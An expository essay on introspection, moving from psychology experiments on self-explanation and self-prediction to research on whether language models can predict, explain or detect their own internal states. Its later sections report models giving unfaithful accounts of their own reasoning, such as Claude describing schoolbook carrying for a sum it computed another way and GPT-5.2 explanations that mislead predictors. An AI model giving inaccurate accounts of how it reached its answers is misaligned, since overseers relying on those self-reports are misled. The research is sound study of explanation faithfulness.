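Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant or the situation, such as whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant in four ways and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't seen the application guessed what the effects would be. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none:

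| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers and observers were both right about intelligence, so they would have agreed whether or not the readers were guessing. The other three results are better evidence of guessing, because readers and observers made similar mistakes. But each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so some of the correlations could easily be low by chance. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests concluded that the readers had some access to their reasons.

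Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports, so the questions were evidently hard even for psychologists who specialised in them.

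*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says she chose the last pair because it felt softest may be right. She doesn't know that the last pair tends to feel softest to people, but looking inward wouldn't tell her this, because she would have to try several arrangements to find out. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, in a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*.

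### Defending the wrong photograph

In the stocking study, some shoppers would have chosen the same pair wherever it was placed, so we can't tell which shoppers' explanations were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

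People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. How sincere a self-explanation sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is faithful.

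The experiment does not show that people normally make up their reasons. A participant who has forgotten which face she chose, and trusts the experimenter to hand her the right one, will naturally look for reasons in the face she is given. If the faces had not been swapped, she might have remembered her real reason. Johansson and colleagues mention the view that invented reasons are the norm, but call it a radical reading of their results.

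Researchers have since obtained the effect with sounds, textures, tastes and moral opinions. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which experimenters offered shoppers jam from pots that opened at both ends, and turned the pots over between tastings. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. The review adds that the original version, which used faces, works better with a live experimenter than on a screen.

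People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils as they saw swapped photographs on a computer. Pupils widen with surprise, and these widened after swaps whether or not people said anything. Afterwards, people identified swaps they had not reported at the time. The researchers conclude that choice blindness is often a reluctance to speak up.

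This is good evidence that the 2005 figures underestimate how many swaps people notice. It is weaker evidence that people notice nearly all of them, because pupils can widen without the person knowing anything is wrong. Also, only 11 people in the first experiment provided data on swaps they never reported. The experiment used no card trick and gave people five seconds to study each picture before explaining their choice, which probably made swaps easier to spot. If people knowingly gave reasons for choosing a picture they had rejected, their explanations were still unfaithful, but because of politeness or confusion.

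### When people report their reasons well

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, credit people with much more self-knowledge. In their main task, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features, such as its size and the traffic nearby. They then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated this from the choices, by finding the feature weights that best accounted for them.

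The two sets of weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they used to turn these weights into a choice. Morris and colleagues think studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged people's awareness partly by assuming that everyone weighs all the features. Only 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' own participants did so.

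This doesn't refute the stocking study, because Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real causes were obvious and plausible, such as the size of a home. But they also expected observers to do equally well. Morris and colleagues showed observers all of one person's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices still described them better.

That looks like privileged access, which researchers now test for in language models with similar comparisons. But someone who has lived on a noisy road may know from experience that traffic bothers her, without any insight into how she made these 100 choices. An observer who had known her for years might have done just as well.

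*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses whether training could improve introspection, and it addresses a similar problem. People who become better at reporting a mental process may only have found a better theory of it. One solution is to train their attention with something unrelated, such as meditation. If they then describe more accurately how they choose between homes, for example, a better theory is a less likely reason, because meditation would have taught them nothing about how people make that choice.

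### Daffodils for charity

People's predictions about themselves go wrong in a more regular way. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked why people expect to behave more generously than their peers, and whether they are too kind to themselves or too cynical about everyone else. In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and how many of their peers would. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results along with those of two similar studies:

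| Behaviour | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students were a little too generous about other people and far too generous about themselves. They would have been much more accurate about themselves if they had given the same estimate they gave for others.

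Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, traced part of the difference to the evidence people use. When predicting exam marks and performance on a laboratory task, people gave more weight to the result they were aiming for if the prediction was about themselves, and more weight to past results if it was about someone else. This made their predictions about others less optimistic and more accurate. People also thought their own targets would be more useful than their past results to someone trying to predict them.

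A professor who never finishes his reviews on time may know his record but still base his forecast on his plans. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict themselves better if they pay attention to how often they have done something before. But knowing the record isn't always enough. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes competitive bridge players who knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their results without bias, but still predicted better results than they got, even with feedback after every session.

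Some of these errors may depend on culture. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) found that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In a study at a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, but Spanish children gave away about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted other children well.

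The figures in the table come from Dunning's research programme and mostly from students, so the gaps may not be the same size for everyone. The underlying bias is better established. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined the results of 124 articles and found that people reliably rate themselves as better than average. But most of that research compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others, and doesn't check what they go on to do.

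### What self-predictions get right

People's forecasts can be too high and still separate those who will do something from those who won't. If every student expected ten more marks than they got, every forecast would be wrong, but the forecasts would still rank the students correctly. In one of the voting studies Dunning describes, people's predictions about their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted. Predictions by peers who knew five facts about each person's view of the election had a correlation of 0.48.

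Dunning takes this as a sign that self-predictions have no special advantage even here. But the peers were told facts such as how interested a person was in the election by that person, so their success depended on the people they were predicting knowing their own minds quite well. A voter might report her interest accurately but give it too much weight in her own forecast, while a peer weighs the same report more sensibly.

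Peers can predict someone's behaviour better than that person can when they know them and the behaviour matters to people. Room-mates and parents predict how long a student's relationship will last better than the student does, and supervisors and colleagues predict surgical trainees' exam results better than the trainees do. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) sets out the psychologist Simine Vazire's model of self-knowledge. In this model, people are the better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety or optimism, but close acquaintances are better judges of how funny or assertive someone is.

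### Explaining a zip

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, write a step-by-step account of how some of these worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, often because people discovered that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Ratings fell little or not at all for procedures, such as following a recipe, or for the plots of films.

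Writing an explanation might only have made people judge their understanding by a stricter standard. Rozenblit and Keil tried to prevent this by using a crossbow as an example to show them beforehand what each rating meant. They also found that people were more overconfident about devices with more of their parts visible. People can work out a lot about such a device while looking at it, and may mistake this for knowledge they have in memory.

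A 2013 study reported that asking people to explain how political policies work lowers their ratings of their own understanding and makes their views more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated its experiments in 2021, people again rated their understanding lower, but their views did not become more moderate.

These experiments are about devices and policies, so applying them to the mind is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because people rarely have to explain their own choices step by step. "I liked her smile" satisfies most listeners, although it leaves out how seeing a smile led to choosing a photograph. Someone who had to supply the missing steps would probably discover that she didn't know them, as with the zip.

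### Habits and mechanisms

The studies of explanation and of prediction mostly involved different people and different behaviour, so they can't show how often someone has one ability without the other, but they do show how it can happen. A shopper who had noticed that she usually takes the last thing she looks at could predict that she would choose the stockings on the right, without knowing why she does this. Nisbett and Wilson likewise knew about the effect of position but could only suggest a cause, that shoppers put off choosing until they have looked at everything.

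Conversely, people can understand an influence on behaviour but not take it into account when they predict their own. Bystanders are less likely to help when other people are present. In an experiment by Balcetis and Dunning, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, and 50 per cent of people helped when they were alone, compared with 23 per cent in a group of three. Other students who read about both situations predicted that helping would fall from 72 to 50 per cent, so they understood roughly how much the presence of others discourages people from helping. But they put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent in both situations.

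Bibb Latané and John Darley, who carried out the original bystander experiments, had found that people expected the presence of others to make no difference to anyone's behavior. Balcetis and Dunning's students may have done better because seeing the two situations side by side drew their attention to the difference. Even so, the students could predict how a change in the situation would affect people in general, which is the kind of prediction that understanding seems to require, but they didn't apply it to themselves.

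Correcting this mistake would make a student's prediction of her own behaviour more accurate, but not exact. She would learn that being with other people roughly halves her chance of helping, but not whether she would be among the 23 per cent who helped anyway.

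## How language models explain and predict themselves

Researchers can copy a language model, train a second model on thousands of the first one's choices, or insert something like a thought into a model to see whether the model detects it. These methods, which psychologists can't use on people, let researchers check a model's reports about itself more directly than a person's.

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It chooses each token by running the text so far through its layers, a calculation called a *forward pass*. Its program consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Unlike a quine, it has no copy of this program to read. Anything it writes about itself has to come from its training data, the text in front of it or its calculations as it runs. Most of the disagreement is about which of these sources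 it draws on.

### Predicting the second letter

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not given. For example, they might show a model the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and ask what the second character of its completion would be. In a separate conversation, they then asked the model to complete the sentence. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". They also asked models whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would recommend the more profitable of two options. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

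The questions were about properties of the model's answer because a model can "predict" the whole answer without knowing anything about itself. It only has to ignore the words that make the question hypothetical and answer as usual.

Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 32.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers, and its accuracy rose to 49.4 per cent on new tasks involving the same properties. For example, a model might learn to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions and then have to predict the second letter of the next animal it would add to a list.

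This improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o has any special knowledge of itself, because an outsider could also learn its habits from 30,000 examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and compared the two:

| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
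| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama, a model from Meta, was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. GPT-4o was also more accurate than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour, so a difference in ability can't explain both results. More training would probably not have closed the first gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. Researchers can use gaps like these to measure a model's privileged access to itself.

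Two further results suggest that the models relied on more than what they had learned from the examples. The training examples included only a model's most likely answer to each question. A model that would name a cat 60 per cent of the time, a bear 30 per cent and a bat 10 per cent should give "a" a 70 per cent chance of being the second letter of its answer. On questions about animals, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When one model was trained to predict the other, the error fell only to 21.3.

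The researchers also trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o answered other questions too. They gave it no new examples of predictions. On questions where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its prediction matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent.

### Running oneself quietly

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The earlier layers might compute that the model would write "Fuji", and the later ones might then extract the second letter. The researchers did not look inside the models to check, but self-simulation would explain why a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does, and why another model has trouble matching them.

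It would also explain the failures. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of an answer. A story takes hundreds of forward passes, and each depends on the tokens the model has already chosen. A model that must immediately name the main character has no time to simulate all those passes.

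A model can simulate itself without understanding how it works. Like the clerk who reruns a modified program, it could do the calculation and report part of the result without knowing why it favours Fuji over Everest. It might not even represent the answer as being about itself. Similarly, someone who loves olives and assumes that everyone else does too will predict her own restaurant order better than a stranger's, without thinking about herself.

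The models had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer under pressure, for example when someone asked "Are you sure?", though users might care more about this behaviour. After training, Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Guessing would have been right half the time, so both had learned something about Llama, but apparently only what others could also learn from its past behaviour. Training models to predict themselves also didn't consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of themselves.

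### Near twins

A model resembles itself more than any other model, so the gap between Llama and GPT-4o is hard to interpret. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for privileged access while controlling for this resemblance. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

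They used pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ shows directly in the probabilities it gives them:

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

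The models were good at grammar whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the correlation between the two measures was never above 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but the match did not improve further when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. The result was similar when models had to choose the better continuation of a text, including nonsense sentences and strings of random words, for which they could not fall back on a correct answer.

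These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before special training. But the objection about resemblance still stands, because GPT-4o and Llama are not very similar. A second Llama, trained from a different random start, might have predicted the first Llama's answers by simulating itself, and done so as well as the first predicted its own. In that case, the first Llama would have had no privileged access to its answers.

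Another experiment concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed that a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and infers from it whether its temperature is high or low.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can accurately report that you have a fever, and the fever caused your report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an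 outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google were prompted to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their reports were no more accurate than chance or than the reports of other models that read the same sentences.

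The temperature result is weak evidence about introspection in general, because temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the model can infer it only from the words it has already written. The proposed definition is more useful, but it may be too strict. Anyone can give Llama the start of a sentence and read off the second letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as having Llama predict the letter. Taken literally, the definition seems to rule out self-simulation, even though Song and colleagues cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged access.

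### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Predicting an answer is different from explaining how one reached it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates that the total is around 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

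When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is a correct way to add, but the model had used a different method. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add by being trained to produce the right totals.

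The false explanation would not mislead anyone trying to predict the model's correct answers, since both methods give 95 for 36 + 59. But the two methods might produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for that sum, but can't make the same mistake with 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. A bad estimate could make either total wrong by ten.

### Training models to explain themselves

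If models learn to explain themselves from text about people, training them on facts about their own workings might improve their explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with small open models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used other methods to find out what was happening inside a model, then trained models to answer three kinds of question about it.

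One kind of question was about features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular things, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed a pattern into the model and asked the model what the pattern responded to. Another kind was about changes to the model's activity. For example, while the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they might replace part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and ask whether its answer would change, and to what. The last kind was about multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The model had to predict whether its answer would be different without the hint, and what it would be.

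For the last two kinds, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a Llama model of about the same size. Both answered questions about Qwen3-8B, and the table shows how often they got the whole answer right:

| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen3-8B before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if its internal activity changes? | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
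| What happens if the hint is removed? | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer in about half of cases. Before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent. The training therefore corrected a large error in what the model reported about its reasons.

The results for features were less clear evidence of self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 for describing the same features. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many weights scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its internal activity and that of Llama 3.1 8B. Models did better when their internal activity was similar to Llama 3.1 8B's, so a close relative did as well as the model itself,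 a pattern Song, Mahowald and Hu had warned about.

Li and colleagues asked what would happen if something were different, including something inside the model. This comes closer to testing understanding than asking about second letters does. But a model could answer the question about hints by simulating itself without the hint. It might do something similar with the changed activity, because the question included the new activity. None of the scores depended on explaining why the answer would change. The trained model was also describing its original version, which was slightly different because of the training.

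*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether models can report their reasons. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The experiment resembles the study of rental homes, except that the researchers chose the weights, so a model couldn't find the right ones by guessing what usually matters. But the models may have stored the weights as a fact about themselves during training, without observing how they made each decision.

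### Does an explanation help anyone predict?

Researchers can rarely trace a model's reasoning as they did for 36 + 59, so they need another way to tell whether its explanations are faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use simulatability as the test, with language models in place of Hase and Bansal's students.

For example, a model reads about a patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and predicts what the first model will conclude about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes this prediction both with and without the explanation. If the first answer depended on age, a faithful explanation should mention age, and the predictor should do better with the explanation than without it.

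The improvement in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. A gain of 6 points is more impressive when there were only 20 points left to gain than when there were 50, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent. This removes a net 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. An increase from 50 to 56 per cent gives only 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12. If the explanation lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, the normalized gain is −0.20.

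The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from real records about illness, income, employment and bank customers, and from dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. With five predictors, the average gain was between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. The explanations helped most with diabetes (42.8 per cent) and least with the driving dilemmas (6.0 per cent).

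If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a predictor with a perfect explanation will sometimes be wrong. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best possible score from always predicting the model's most likely answer. The limit was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 34.9 per cent. Variation in the models' answers therefore did not cause most of the shortfall.

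Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car carry on, explaining that it would not take active measures since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to let the car carry on again.

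The explanations might have helped simply because they were sensible. To test this, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain therefore came from reasons that an outsider could have supplied, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess what readers of a job application would say.

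Mayne and colleagues think the remaining advantage comes from privileged self-knowledge. Most of the models write out reasoning before they answer, so they might have learned their reasons by reading it. The Gemma 3 models do not do this, and they had the smallest advantage (1.7 points), though it was probably not due to chance.

The researchers describe a normalized gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness, but an explanation can improve prediction without being faithful. Suppose a model uses people's postcodes to decide on loans, but the explanation it generates is that it uses their incomes. If people in the same postcode tend to have similar incomes, the false explanation will still help the predictor. The measure is also useless when a model always adds correctly, as with the network that adds on a circle, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

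### More confident, hardly more accurate

People may get less from these explanations than other models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, then asked them to predict its answers to variations of those questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car.

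The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with GPT-4's explanations. This normalized gain of about 0.05, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people away from a correct prediction.

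When language models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. The models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, and part of the gain may have come from explanations making them more likely to attempt one.

The volunteers' results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, who used newer models and different questions. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and explanations from later models might help people more. But Mayne and colleagues had no human predictors, so their figures show how much information a language model can extract from an explanation, and a person might extract less. The volunteers' confidence also rose far more than their accuracy, which is a concern for anyone who relies on such explanations to judge when to trust a model.

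### Noticing an injected thought

Researchers can test whether a model can report what is happening inside it by adding a known pattern to its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's activity as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity as it read a comparison text, which left a pattern that represents capital letters. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

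Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and associated it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. When concepts were injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named them about 20 per cent of the time, and other Claude models did so less often. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up the other details they gave about the experience, such as that the thought seemed "overly intense".

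Lindsey counts a model's accurate report of an internal state as introspection only if the report depends on that state, the model did not work it out by reading its own output, and the model registered the state as its own. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and add "love" simply because that is now the most likely word. The report would be accurate even though the model had not recognised its own state. It is harder for a model to answer correctly in this way when asked whether it notices an unusual thought, but Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that the models he tested registered their states as their own.

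In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model's account of its own intentions depended on its earlier activity. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said it was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This experiment resembles the trick with the photographs, except that Lindsey changed the internal evidence as well as the outcome.

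### An unusual state or an altered one

Singh and colleagues suspected that a model might report an injected thought whenever anything was out of the ordinary. Lindsey's main test had only normal trials and trials with an injection, so something was unusual only when the model's activity had been altered. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, in which they left the model's activity alone but put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt.

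The researchers couldn't alter the activity of the Claude models, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could to some extent tell trials with an injected thought from normal trials, as Lindsey's models had. But they often reported an injected thought when there was only a strange instruction. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injected thoughts from strange instructions.

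This weakens the claim that the models were detecting changes to their activity as such, at least for open models. The implications for Claude are less clear. In a separate experiment, Lindsey's models could copy out a sentence and also name a concept that he had injected while they were reading it, so in that case they could distinguish the text from the injected thought. But naming a concept may not be part of detecting it. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald suggesting that models can notice an injection without being able to identify it.

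Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity. After seeing some examples from each group, the model could sort new sentences the same way, which seemed to show that it had access to this activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well using only the sentences' words. When they used groups that still depended on the model's activity but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did barely better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

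Singh and colleagues argue that even real privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A rule added to a network could print "my activations were altered" whenever the network's total activity exceeds some limit. The rule could be very accurate, and no outsider could match it by reading the prompt. But it would only react to the activity, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke, without representing it as something to examine. They think showing more than this would take evidence about the network's internal organisation, as well as better behavioural tests.

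This is a reasonable standard for introspection, but a model can also come to understand itself in other ways. If Claude 3.5 Haiku read Anthropic's study of how it adds, it would learn about the two paths as any other reader would, without privileged access. If it then worked out that disabling the path for the last digit should leave its totals about the right size but often wrong in the final digit, it would understand something about its own algorithm that it got wrong when it described carrying the 1.
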